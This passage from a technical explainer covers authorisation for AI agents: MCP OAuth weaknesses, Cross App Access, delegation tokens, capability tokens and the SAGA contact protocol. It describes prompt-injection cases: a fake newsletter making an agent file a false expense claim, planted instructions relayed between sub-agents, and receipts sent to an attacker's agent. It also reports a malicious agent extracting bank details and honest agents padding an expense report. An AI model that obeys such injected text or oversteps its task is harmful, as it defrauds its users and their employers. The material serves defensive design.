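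Open registration is still dangerous. An attacker can register a client whose callback is the attacker's own server and send Alice a link to her company's genuine login page. She logs in and approves, and her browser delivers the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help against a login that the attacker started. Seven of the nine public vulnerability records from the study concern this flaw. The July revision came two months after the study, so the figures can't show whether deployed servers have improved since.

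In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, found a higher share, with 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. This figure is not comparable with the 40.55%. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error, so the sample was unlikely to include well-protected servers. Also, some servers without OAuth used fixed tokens or API keys instead, although many of those tokens were empty or easy to guess. Padilla counted servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential in only one scan, and found 106 of 464, or about 23%.

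Even so, the 640 servers that Padilla confirmed offered 687 tools for running operating-system commands without authentication. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports open servers at Fortune 500 companies, some of which exposed employees' personal data.

Padilla blames defaults more than careless developers. MCP's designers first had local servers in mind, and the standard tool for creating a server still produces one without authentication. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) offers some support. It compares servers hosted by Smithery, a platform that puts a login gateway in front of everything it hosts, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of Smithery's servers were open, compared with 35% of the others, though that was only seven servers. Defaults are a plausible explanation, since developers on Smithery get authentication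 without having to set it up.

*CVE-2026-81098* (2026), a vulnerability notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an August 2026 case involving the MCP server for the communications company Telnyx. The server accepted requests without a credential and carried them out with its own stored keys, so anyone who could reach it could act with its operator's authority.

### A scope does not judge the purpose of a call

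Suppose the finance server implements every check correctly, and Alice's agent reads another fake newsletter, containing a hidden instruction to file a €450 claim for a hotel stay that never happened. The agent's client attaches the token as usual. The server files the claim because the signature is valid, the token hasn't expired, the audience is the finance server and the scope is `claims:write`.

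The token shows that Alice allowed this program to file claims, but not why the agent is filing this one. The same applies if the agent exceeds its instructions without an attacker, or if a permitted server's tool description misleads it.

The company could limit the damage by splitting `claims:write` into separate scopes for hotels, flights and meals. An agent with permission only for hotels could still file false hotel claims, but not false claims for flights or meals. The finance server or a gateway would still have to enforce the daily limit on claims.

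Tigera's post *MCP’s Auth Hardening* welcomes the July changes but points out that the specification still does not cover authorisation of individual requests, delegation or audit. Tigera is a security vendor with a commercial interest in such gaps, but the specification supports its claim about individual requests. It defines how a client obtains and presents a token, and leaves the server to decide whether to allow each call.

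The gap also matters after something goes wrong. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent is technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. If Alice's company disputes the €450 claim, its records will show that she approved the expense agent that morning, but not whether she was entitled to let software file claims in her name or who should repay the money.

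## Central approval by an organisation and delegation between agents

When Alice lets an agent use a work service, she makes a decision about her employer's data, and her employer may never learn of it. Suppose the company's file-sharing service, `files.example`, offers a tool server from which her agent can fetch scanned receipts. An outside firm runs the service and its authorisation server, `auth.files.example`. Alice signs in there with her company login and approves the agent on the consent page. The company's identity provider, the system that signs staff in to their work services, handles only the sign-in. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, explain that the approval passes directly between the two applications, here the agent and the file-sharing service, so the identity provider can't detect it.

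The company therefore has no list of these connections and no way to refuse one. Model Context Protocol adds that staff have to approve each server separately and can connect a personal account to a work tool. Okta, which sells identity providers, warns in *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* that some connections rely on fixed credentials written into the software.

### Approval through the employer's identity provider

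Under Cross App Access, the identity provider decides whether one application may use another on an employee's behalf. Parecki and colleagues describe the method in an IETF draft from May 2026. MCP has adopted it as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026).

Alice signs in to the expense agent through her company's identity provider, `login.acme.example`. The agent's client receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is, addressed to that client alone. When the agent needs a receipt, the client sends the assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the file service. The identity provider checks that the assertion was addressed to the client presenting it, so another program can't use a stolen copy.

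The identity provider then applies the administrator's policy. Okta's *Cross App Access* reduces this to two questions: whether the company has approved the AI tool, and whether the user's role allows AI access to the data. The identity provider can also grant fewer scopes than the client requested. If it agrees, it signs a second statement, the identity assertion grant, which might contain these fields:

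```
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://auth.files.example",
  "client_id": "https://expenses.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.files.example",
  "scope": "receipts:read",
  "jti": "9e43f81b",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

The `jti` field is a unique ID, and `iat` is the time of issue. The grant looks like an access token, but the tool server would not accept it because its audience is the file service's authorisation server. The client presents the grant to that server at `auth.files.example` and proves its own identity. The server checks the signature and expiry time, and confirms that it is the grant's only audience and that `client_id` matches the client making the request. It then issues its own access token for the tool server, without Alice seeing a consent page.

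The company can refuse a connection, but it can't force the file service to accept one, so Model Context Protocol slightly exaggerates when it calls the identity provider the authoritative decision-maker. Under the draft, the service's authorisation server applies its own policy and may narrow or reject the request. Atlassian, whose tool server supports the extension, likewise issues its own tokens after checking the company's assertion.

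The method is meant for connections between organisations. The company runs the finance server's authorisation server, so it can set the policy there directly. The draft forbids an identity provider from turning its own grant into an access token within one domain, because this could accidentally widen the agent's rights.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the MCP extension. Anthropic added the extension to Claude, and Model Context Protocol lists seven supporting services, including Asana, Figma and Atlassian. Atlassian describes its support as a private beta, so some of these services may not yet offer it to every customer.

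### What the administrator sets up

According to Parecki and colleagues, before an AI agent can use a file service, both the company's identity provider and the service's authorisation server must recognise the agent's client. The file service must also trust the identity provider for sign-in and for these grants, and the company must permit the agent to act for its staff there with a specific set of scopes.

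In Okta's product, an administrator registers the agent and adds a "managed connection" to an authorisation server. Okta's *Connect an AI agent to an authorization server*, written for an early-access release, describes three settings for scopes: "Allow all", "Only allow" and "Disallow". For an agent with one job, "Only allow", which is an allowlist, is safer than "Disallow", which blocks only the scopes the administrator lists. Under "Disallow", if a file service later added a scope for sharing files publicly, the agent could obtain it unless the administrator noticed and blocked it.

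The policy can follow people's roles. The Agentic AI Foundation describes access tied to an employee's groups, so that it changes when they join, change department or leave. The file service has to match the name in the grant to the right account. WorkOS recommends matching on the permanent subject identifier and falling back on the email address for older accounts. The fallback needs care because a company may give a former employee's address to someone new.

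Under central approval, Alice no longer has to approve each connection, but she also loses the consent page that showed her a connection was being made. That page was a weak defence, since she might have clicked through it. According to WorkOS, when a server refuses a call under this scheme, Claude runs the exchange silently and retries the call without a prompt. If the administrator has enabled twenty servers for all staff, a hijacked agent could obtain tokens for all twenty without Alice noticing. A separate list of connections for each agent, as in Okta's product, limits this risk better than one list for each employee.

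### What revocation reaches

Suppose the administrator removes the expense agent's connection to the file service at 10:00. The identity provider refuses all new requests immediately, but it can't recall what it and the file service have already issued. Using sample lifetimes from the draft, the agent's existing credentials would last as follows:

| Credential | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| Grant issued at 9:58, valid for five minutes | 10:03 |
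| Access token issued at 9:59, valid for one day | 9:59 the next day |
| API key that Alice gave the agent last month | when someone cancels it at the file service |

The delay can be slightly longer than the table shows. The draft lets a client reuse the same grant while it is valid, so at 10:02 the agent could obtain a new access token that lasts until 10:02 the next day. These lifetimes are only examples, and the file service could issue tokens that last ten minutes. The draft also advises against giving the client a refresh token, a long-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Without one, the client must return to the identity provider for a new grant.

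A faster method is for the identity provider to notify the file service. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system notify another when it has ended a session or disabled a user. A service that receives such a notice must stop accepting the affected tokens. Subscribing to these notices is optional, so the administrator needs to check whether each service subscribes.

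Revocation can also miss connections that Alice approved herself. An agent may fall back on the ordinary consent page when a service doesn't support the new grant. A service that supports both methods might therefore let Alice approve a connection the company has refused. To prevent this, the company needs the file service to turn off individual consent for company accounts. Cross App Access also doesn't control connections to a tool server that requires no login.

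### An identity for the agent itself

A token for Alice's agent contains her name and a client ID. Thousands of copies of a program may share that client ID, so it doesn't always show which copy sent a request. Kasselman and colleagues propose giving each agent its own identity in the Internet-Draft `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth`, last revised under that name in July 2026 (revision 03). The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own, according to the original draft's status page.

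The draft treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs to identify itself to other programs. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://acme.example/agents/expense-alice`, in the format used by SPIFFE, a widely used system for identifying workloads. Anyone could copy this identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key.

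Before issuing an agent a credential, the company's provisioning system can check which machine the agent is running on, whether its software matches an approved version and who deployed it. If the checks succeed, the agent receives a credential that expires soon and renews automatically. The system can repeat the checks at each renewal and shut an agent out by refusing to renew.

Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern", partly because the keys don't identify the agent. Their draft also forbids giving the language model access to any of the agent's credentials, because injected text could cause the model to reveal them.

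The provisioning checks can detect altered software but not a hijacked model, so Alice's agent could still renew its credential after reading the fake newsletter.

#### Signed requests

An agent can prove that it holds the key when it opens a connection, as in mutual TLS, where both sides present certificates during the handshake. But if a gateway is between the agent and the finance server, the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens another one. The finance server then receives the gateway's certificate rather than the agent's.

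The agent can instead sign each request. In one scheme the draft recommends, the signature covers the method, the path, a hash of the content and the agent's credential. If someone changes a claim from €180 to €1,800 in transit, the hash no longer matches the content and the finance server can reject the request.

A signature doesn't prevent every misuse of a copied request. The signed path doesn't include the server's name, so the request might also work at another server with the same path unless the agent signs the name too. An attacker could also send the same request twice. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, audience restrictions and unique IDs that let a server recognise repeats.

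### From Alice to her agent to a sub-agent

Suppose the expense agent starts a smaller agent that searches Alice's earlier claims for duplicates. This duplicate checker needs to read claims on the finance server, but it does not need to file any.

The expense agent can delegate to the duplicate checker using OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693. It sends its own token and one that identifies the duplicate checker to the company's authorisation server, and requests a new token with narrower rights. Handing over the expense agent's own token would be simpler, but the duplicate checker could then file claims as well, and the finance server couldn't distinguish the two agents.

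The new token can represent impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the duplicate checker appears simply as Alice. Under delegation, the token names Alice and also the agent acting for her, in a field called `act`:

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | `alice` | `alice` |
| `aud` | finance server | finance server |
| `scope` | `claims:read` | `claims:read` |
| `act` | absent | duplicate checker, with the expense agent nested inside |

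Delegation lets the finance server apply stricter rules to the duplicate checker than to Alice, and log which agent read a claim. With impersonation, an investigator would have to work out which agent it was from other records.

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in the `client_id` field and the user's in `sub`. This is enough when one agent works alone, but Parecki and colleagues warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. For example, if the expense agent's client starts several sub-agents, they could all share one client ID.

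#### Rights that shrink at each step

Each agent should receive no more authority than the party that delegated to it, and usually less:

| Party | Rights at the finance server |
|---|---|
| Alice | file, read and cancel her claims; approve her team's claims |
| Expense agent | file and read Alice's claims |
| Duplicate checker | read Alice's claims for five minutes |

If the rights in the three rows are *A*, *E* and *D*, the duplicate checker should be able to do only what lies in all three sets:

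*A* ∩ *E* ∩ *D*

If the finance server checks Alice's access at each request, the duplicate checker loses access as soon as she does. If the authorisation server checks it only when issuing a token, the duplicate checker keeps its old access until the token expires.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the description of an old claim, telling any agent that reads it to file a new claim for €450. The duplicate checker reads the description and tries to file the claim, but the finance server rejects the request because the checker's token permits only reading. However, the checker could also repeat the instruction in its report to the expense agent, which is allowed to file claims. Narrow tokens limit what each agent can do directly, but they don't stop an agent from passing a malicious instruction back to the agent that delegated the task.

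Under RFC 8693, a server bases its access decision on the subject and the current actor, and treats earlier actors recorded in the chain as history only. A finance server that follows this rule can't refuse a trusted agent's request on the grounds that an untrusted agent started it. SEAgent, described earlier, blocks such requests, so a company that wants the same protection needs an additional rule.

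Cross App Access doesn't yet specify how to carry a delegation chain to an outside service. The grant can include an `act` field, and a client may send a token that identifies an actor, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to future extensions to define how that token is processed. They warn that a client could pair Alice's valid assertion with a token from an unrelated or less trusted agent, and obtain a grant that overstates that agent's authority. An extension therefore has to define how the identity provider verifies that Alice's authority may be delegated to that agent.

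### Transaction tokens

A service can also leak authority after it receives a valid request. The finance server might consist of separate programs for receiving a claim, converting the currency and scheduling the payment. If each program passes Alice's access token to the next, the token may end up in a log or a crash report. Someone who found it there could use it to file other claims until it expired.

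Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token at the start. For a €180 hotel claim, this token could contain Alice's identity, the amount, details of the caller and a unique transaction ID. The internal programs pass it along instead of the access token. The transaction token is typically short-lived. It can't be used as an access token or for another transaction, and it is not valid if the amount is changed.

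A thief who found the transaction token in a log could therefore do very little with it. But the token does not protect against a false claim from a hijacked agent, because the finance server would issue a valid token for that claim too.

A program may also continue a chain by exchanging a transaction token for an access token to an outside service, such as a bank. The authorisation server that handles the exchange needs to limit the new token to the original payment, because otherwise the last step in the chain would carry more rights than the steps before it.

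### Approval while Alice is away

Alice's policy requires her approval for claims over €500. This causes a problem when she is on a train and the agent is running on a company server, because she has to give approval on a consent page in her browser, which the agent can't open for her.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an OpenID standard for this situation. The agent asks the authorisation server for permission to file a €900 claim. The server contacts Alice separately, for instance through an app on her phone, and she approves or refuses there. If she approves, the server issues a token to the agent, which never handles her password.

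An "Approve" button in the agent's own window gives less assurance, because a hijacked agent could display a false description or falsely report that Alice had clicked. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require a grant from the authorisation server even when the user has confirmed locally.

Alice still needs to know what she is approving. If the agent writes the approval message she sees on her phone, injected text can make a false claim look ordinary. The authorisation server could avoid this by building the message from the claim itself. The request can carry the claim's details in `authorization_details`, a structured field that Parecki and colleagues support in their draft. This field could specify one €900 claim for a named hotel, which the scope `claims:large` can't do.

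CIBA is poorly suited to tasks where the need for approval arises partway through. Suppose the agent submits a claim in dollars that turns out to exceed €500 when the finance server converts it. Only the client can start an approval request in CIBA, so the finance server would have to refuse the claim and rely on the agent to begin again. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that mid-task approvals may need further specification.

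### Whether to extend OAuth or replace it

Most of the mechanisms so far reuse OAuth and older systems for identifying software. IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that the problem with agent identity is "an assembly gap", not a lack of standards. According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman likewise objected at a June meeting of the workload identity group to the habit of inventing new "AI" protocols.

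The best argument for this position is experience. Companies already use OAuth and related standards to sign people in, withdraw access and record who did what, and researchers have spent years finding attacks on these standards. MCP could adopt known defences against mix-up attacks and tokens sent to the wrong audience. Developers of a new protocol would have to build similar confidence from scratch. The draft's writers have a stake in the outcome. Their employers, as listed in the version hosted by the IETF (2026), include Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity systems, as well as AWS and OpenAI.

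#### Capability tokens

Supporters of capability tokens want authority to travel with the token, so that an agent can narrow it without asking a central server. Macaroons, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2014, show how this works. The file service has a secret key *k* and creates a token with an identifier and a signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

HMAC is a hash that depends on a key. The service gives the token to the expense agent, which can add the condition "receipts folder only" by using the old signature as the key for a new one:

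*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "receipts folder only")

The agent gives a sub-agent the identifier, the condition and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. The sub-agent can add another condition, such as an expiry time, in the same way. It can't remove the first condition, because that would require *s*₀, which it can't feasibly calculate from *s*₁. The file service knows *k*, so it can recompute the signatures and check every condition.

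A strong argument for capability tokens is that an agent starting a hundred sub-agents can give each one a narrower token without calling an authorisation server a hundred times. The cryptography also prevents a sub-agent from widening its own token, whereas token exchange relies on the authorisation server to apply its policy correctly.

The drawback is that Alice's company cannot see the narrowing. An agent could pass a token to a stranger's agent, and the identity provider would have no record of it, which is the problem Cross App Access was meant to solve. A basic macaroon also works for anyone who holds it, although a condition can require the holder to prove they have a particular key. The file service can cancel the original token and every token derived from it, but only after someone discovers the misuse.

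Capability tokens suit short-lived sub-agents within one task, where the company has approved the parent agent's connection and every token expires within minutes. For connections to outside services, Cross App Access gives the company more control. Neither method determines which rights a task requires. Kasselman and colleagues say their draft does not cover how to translate a user's instruction into permissions, and a capability token contains only the conditions that somebody added.

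#### New identity protocols

The case for new agent identity protocols is strongest when the two sides share no identity provider. Cross App Access works at the file service because that service already trusts the company's identity provider to sign Alice in. The travel firm has no such arrangement, and its agent may deal with customers from thousands of companies.

The expense agent can't use its file service grant at the travel firm either, because Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing a grant at a different authorisation server. Each further step needs a grant from an identity provider that the next service trusts, or some other mechanism. OAuth can support agreements between organisations, but someone has to establish them first. If two agents' owners have never dealt with each other, a new protocol would have to provide a way to verify identities and let each owner decide whom to trust.

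## Contact rules between agents with different owners: SAGA

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol, built and tested at Northeastern University, that could let the travel firm find out who owns Alice's agent and decide whether to answer it. Each owner writes a contact policy, which lists the agents that may contact theirs. A central service called the Provider applies that policy when one agent asks to reach another.

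After this introduction the two agents talk directly, so the Provider doesn't carry their messages. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for the NDSS security conference, presents a newer version with formal proofs and backup copies of the Provider. This version also supports Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), through which agents advertise what they do and contact each other. According to the 2025 paper, A2A alone cannot enforce an owner's rules about who may contact their agent.

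### Registration by a verified person

Every agent in SAGA belongs to a person. Suppose Tom looks after the travel firm's invoice agent. He uses his email address as his identifier, picks a passphrase and creates a signing key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns which key, issues him a certificate. The Provider uses an outside identity service to confirm that Tom is human, then stores his certificate and a hash of his passphrase.

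Tom can now register the agent. Its full name, `tom@travel.example:invoices`, combines his identifier with a name he chooses. He submits its device name, IP address, port and contact policy. He also generates a key pair for encrypted connections, a long-term pair for access control, and a batch of one-time pairs. He sends the public keys to the Provider and leaves the private keys with the agent.

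Tom signs the agent's address, its long-term keys and every one-time key, so changing any of them invalidates a signature. The Provider verifies the signatures and checks that no other agent has the same name or address. It then stores and signs the record. The agent will show this signature to other agents to prove that it is registered.

### A contact policy with four rules

A contact policy matches patterns against the caller's name. Each rule also sets a budget, the number of one-time keys that a matching caller may obtain. Syros and colleagues give this example:

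| Rule | Caller | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| 2 | `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
| 3 | `*@company.com:*` | 25 |
| 4 | `bob@mail.com:*` | 100 |

If Alice's calendar agent calls, it matches the first three rules. SAGA applies only the most specific match, rule 1, so the agent can obtain 15 keys. Her expense agent matches only rule 3 and can obtain 25 keys, while a colleague's calendar agent can obtain 10 under rule 2. A stranger's agent matches no rule, so the Provider returns −1. A budget of zero would mean that the caller had used up its keys.

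An owner can block a caller with a rule that sets its budget to −1. This is easy to get wrong because the most specific matching rule takes precedence. Suppose someone breaks into `company.com` and the owner sets rule 3 to −1 to block the whole company. Rules 1 and 2 are narrower, so every calendar agent there can still obtain keys. Syros and colleagues also give no tie-break for overlapping rules when neither is clearly narrower, such as rule 2 and a rule for `alice@company.com:*`.

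The travel firm wants to hear from customers at thousands of companies, so it needs either a rule for each company or a very broad pattern. If it uses a broad pattern, it relies mainly on the budget to limit contact.

### From the first query to the access token

Suppose Tom's policy gives agents at Alice's company 15 keys each. When her expense agent wants an invoice, the protocol runs as follows:

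1. Alice's agent opens an encrypted connection to the Provider and asks to contact Tom's agent.
2. The Provider checks Tom's policy and the number of keys that the caller has left. If both allow the contact, it sends the address, certificates and public keys of Tom's agent, plus a single one-time key, and takes one off the caller's remaining budget.
3. Alice's agent verifies Tom's signatures on the address and the one-time key.
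4. It connects to Tom's agent, and each agent checks the other's certificate.
5. It sends Tom's agent the one-time key and its own record, which the Provider signed at registration. Tom's agent verifies both.
6. The two agents compute a shared secret.
7. Tom's agent creates an access token that contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests and the caller's public access key. It encrypts the token with a key derived from the shared secret, stores a copy and sends it to Alice's agent.
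8. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. Tom's agent checks that it issued the token to this caller, that the token hasn't expired and that some of the quota remains.

Both agents discard the token when the task is done. If it runs out before then, Alice's agent has to get another one-time key from the Provider.

Step 6 uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret without sending it. Both know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. Tom's agent has a one-time secret *x* and the public value *g*ˣ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ˣ by *p*. Alice's agent has a long-term secret *y* and the public value *g*ʸ mod *p*. Each raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret:

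(*g*ʸ)ˣ = (*g*ˣ)ʸ = *g*ˣʸ mod *p*

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *x* = 4 and *y* = 3, the public values are 4 and 10. Tom's agent computes 10⁴ mod 23 and Alice's computes 4³ mod 23, and both get 18. An eavesdropper who sees the public values would have to work out *x* or *y* from them, which takes seconds with numbers this small but is infeasible at realistic sizes. The actual implementation does this more efficiently with an elliptic curve, Curve25519.

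The token names the caller's access key, so a thief who copies only the token fails the check in step 8. This improves on MCP's bearer tokens. The Provider decides whether to introduce the agents, but ordinary software in the receiving agent has to enforce the limits on every later request.

### How much a permitted caller can do

A one-time key buys one token, and a token covers a fixed number of requests, so the two limits multiply. With 15 keys and a quota of ten requests per token, a caller can make at most

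15 × 10 = 150 requests

before the owner has to act to let it continue. The expiry time may not slow the caller much, since it can ask for the next key as soon as it has spent the last token.

However, the limit applies to each agent separately, and the protocol doesn't limit how many agents a person can register. Rule 3 in the example gives 25 keys to every agent at `company.com`. A dishonest employee with ten agents could therefore make 2,500 requests, if the owner had uploaded the 250 keys needed. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, because each agent needs a unique registration. Registration lets an investigator trace the ten agents to the employee, but each agent still gets its own 25 keys.

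A limit on the number of requests also does little to limit the harm that each request can do. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which Mallory's malicious agent asks Bob's honest agent for Bob's expenses from a conference trip, his email address, and his bank account number "for reimbursement". Bob's agent supplies all of it in its first reply, when Mallory's agent would still have had 149 requests left.

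Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In a test by Laws and colleagues, two honest agents compiled a joint expense report of $2,155 for the same trip, including $15 for a Netflix renewal that one of them had found in Bob's inbox. Both agents had permission to talk, and SAGA does not regulate the content of permitted conversations.

### What happens to live tokens when a rule is withdrawn

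Suppose Tom notices that a caller is trying to get other customers' invoices and blocks it. The Provider will refuse the caller's next query, but the caller may already hold a token, and step 8 doesn't involve the Provider.

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about whether removing an agent from the contact list disables a token it already holds. According to the paper's security analysis, the token stops working once the victim's owner has removed the agent. In the protocol, however, the receiving agent checks only the token's holder, expiry and quota, and a caller with a valid token can open a new connection without going back to the Provider. Removing the caller from the list therefore doesn't disable its token unless the receiving agent's software does something that the protocol leaves out.

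With a quota of ten, that might mean ten more requests, but a caller that had prepared could make many more. The Provider releases one key per query to limit the damage from a compromised agent, but the protocol doesn't require a caller to use one key before asking for another. A malicious caller could collect all 15 keys on its first morning and exchange them for 15 tokens, each good for ten requests. Tom's block would then not stop the caller from making all 150 requests before the tokens expired. Any keys it hadn't exchanged might still work too, because the protocol doesn't require the receiving agent to check the policy again before issuing a token.

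A fix that looks easy is for Tom's agent to keep its own copy of the contact policy and check the caller against it at each request. The check would add almost no overhead because the copy is local. In an emergency, Tom can also shut his agent down.

Short-lived tokens would help as well, but they put more load on the Provider. The 2026 slides estimate that SAGA could support about 270 million agents, with the registries split across seven groups of servers. That figure seems to assume that tokens last 24 hours. If 270 million agents each renew one token a day, the Provider handles about 187,500 renewals a minute, which fits the measured rate of 100,000 to 200,000 requests. With one-hour tokens, the same rate would support about 11 million agents.

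### The cost in time

A smaller request quota also limits exposure, at the price of more trips to the Provider. For *m* requests and a quota of *Q* requests per token, Syros and colleagues model the added time as

*C*(*m*) = (round trip + cryptography) × ⌈*m* / *Q*⌉

where the brackets mean that the result is rounded up to a whole number of tokens. They measured 7 milliseconds (ms) of cryptography per token. If the round trip to the Provider takes 150 ms, each token costs 157 ms, and 100 requests work out as follows:

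| Quota | Tokens needed | Total added time | Added time per request | Most requests with 15 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.7 s | 157 ms | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.57 s | 15.7 ms | 150 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.157 s | 1.57 ms | 1,500 |

The last column shows the exposure an owner accepts in return for speed. A caller with 15 keys would need a quota of at least seven to finish 100 requests. Raising the quota from 10 to 100 multiplies the exposure by ten but saves only about 14 ms per request, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to reply. For most agents, a quota near ten or below therefore seems the better choice.

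The formula is somewhat optimistic because it counts only one round trip to the Provider. Setting up an encrypted connection normally takes extra trips, and the caller also has to request the token from the other agent.

The 2025 paper includes three task tests with a quota of ten. It assumes one agent in Asia, one in Europe and a Provider on the US west coast, and estimates the network delays from public measurements:

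| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | SAGA's overhead | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| File a joint expense report | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
| Write a blog post together | Qwen-2.5 | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

The overhead matches that of a single token with a round trip of 158 ms. According to the paper's table, its share is less than 0.6% for the expense report and about half as large for the calendar task, but "less than 0.6%" appears in the text as the calendar task's share.

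All the agents completed their tasks. The standard was fairly strict for the expense report, where the total had to match a known answer, and very loose for the blog post, which passed if an agent saved it under the expected file name.

These percentages are out of date because models have become faster. Laws and colleagues repeated the tasks in 2026 with newer models and a Provider whose parts were on opposite coasts of the United States. SAGA added 0.323 s. Scheduling a meeting with GPT-5.4-mini took only 8.9 s without it, so SAGA's share of the total time rose to 3.5%, which is still small.

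### Eight attacks on the protocol

To test the defences, Syros and colleagues implemented eight kinds of malicious agent:

| Attack | What the malicious agent does | Where SAGA stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | connects without a valid certificate | the receiving agent refuses the encrypted connection |
| A2 | connects without a one-time key or token | the receiving agent ends the session |
| A3 | presents an expired or used-up token | the receiving agent's token check |
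| A4 | presents another agent's signed record as its own | the receiving agent's signature check |
| A5 | uses a token issued to another agent | the receiving agent finds that the access key doesn't match |
| A6 | asks to contact an agent whose policy excludes it | the Provider withholds the one-time key |
| A7 | tries to register copies of itself | the Provider's human verification |
| A8 | makes requests with its own valid token | nowhere, until the token expires or its quota runs out |

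The slides describe all eight as "successfully mitigated". That overstates the result for A8, in which a caller has permission and abuses it. SAGA can only limit how long the abuse lasts, as with Mallory's agent.

The defence against A5 also assumes that the thief has nothing but the token. If an agent shares its private keys with an accomplice, or copies itself to another machine, the second agent passes as the first. It gets no extra rights and draws on the same budget, but the other side cannot tell which of the two it is talking to.

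These tests show that the software works as its designers intended against attacks they chose. The formal proofs in the newer version go further by considering an attacker who can intercept any message and make up new ones but can't break the cryptography. Two automated tools, Verifpal and ProVerif, confirm that such an attacker can't fake a registration, pose as another agent or read a conversation. The proofs don't cover what agents tell each other, and the slides list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal.

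### People, addresses and outgoing contact

SAGA's defence against self-registration (A7) depends on human verification when a person opens an account. To register an agent later, the owner needs only the passphrase and the signing key. Syros and colleagues designed SAGA mainly for agents on people's own devices, where both are likely to be stored. An agent that found them could register a new agent in its owner's name, much as Alice's agent might use an administrator's password from an old email. The paper rules this out by assuming that nobody compromises a user's credentials. An owner who wants that assumption to hold should keep the signing key on a separate device.

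Verifying a person's identity also doesn't establish their intentions. A fraudster can pass an identity check and then persuade Alice to add his agent to her policy, a risk the paper acknowledges. SAGA would at least record which verified person owned the agent.

SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public IP address, so that other agents can reach it directly. This is a poor fit for its focus on personal devices, because laptops and phones are usually behind a home router or a company firewall and share an address with other machines. The owner's signature also covers the address, so if Alice's agent ran on her laptop, she would have to sign and submit a new record whenever she changed networks. An agent on a company server has neither problem.

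The most serious gap for Alice is that contact policies cover only incoming contact. Suppose her agent follows an instruction in the fake hotel newsletter to send the receipts to another agent, which the attacker has registered under his own name. The Provider looks up the attacker's policy, which allows contact from anyone, and supplies a key. Alice's policy doesn't apply, because her agent initiated the contact. To stop this, her company would need its own outgoing filter or rules on outgoing contact like those in MAGIQ, another system, which also adds message budgets.

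Contact policies also don't protect her from injected instructions in a permitted agent's replies.

### A dishonest Provider

Two owners who use SAGA don't need an agreement with each other, but both have to trust the same Provider. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol but may try to learn who talks to whom. They suggest that SAGA could support several Providers, but nobody has yet designed a protocol for them to work together.

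Laws and colleagues, who include two of SAGA's own designers, examine what happens if that trust is misplaced. A hacker or an employee of the cloud company might take over part of the Provider. They carried out 16 attacks from this position, which fall into six categories:

| Category | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| keep people out | 2 | change a new user's password before storing it |
| hide who owns an agent | 1 | skip the human check |
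| steal private data | 2 | copy passwords at registration |
| block changes to an agent | 2 | discard a request to revoke an agent and report success |
| allow forbidden contact | 4 | give a caller all of an agent's one-time keys |
| prevent permitted contact | 5 | delete an agent's one-time keys so that nobody can reach it |

The false report of a revocation is especially bad for Tom because he would believe he had blocked a caller when he hadn't. Leaked one-time keys are hard to recover from, since whoever has them can try to start sessions later without asking the Provider.

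The newer version of SAGA uses Raft, a method for keeping several copies of a database in agreement, but the extra copies don't solve this problem. With 2*f* + 1 copies, Raft keeps working if up to *f* of them fail, but it assumes that the working copies send correct information.

The owners' signatures give more protection, because a Provider can't redirect Alice's agent to an impostor unless it can sign the impostor's address as Tom. In the 2025 implementation, however, the certificate authority runs as part of the Provider, so a dishonest Provider could certify its own key as Tom's and sign anything in his name. The protocol calls for an external authority, and a real deployment should have one.

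#### Agreement among copies that may lie

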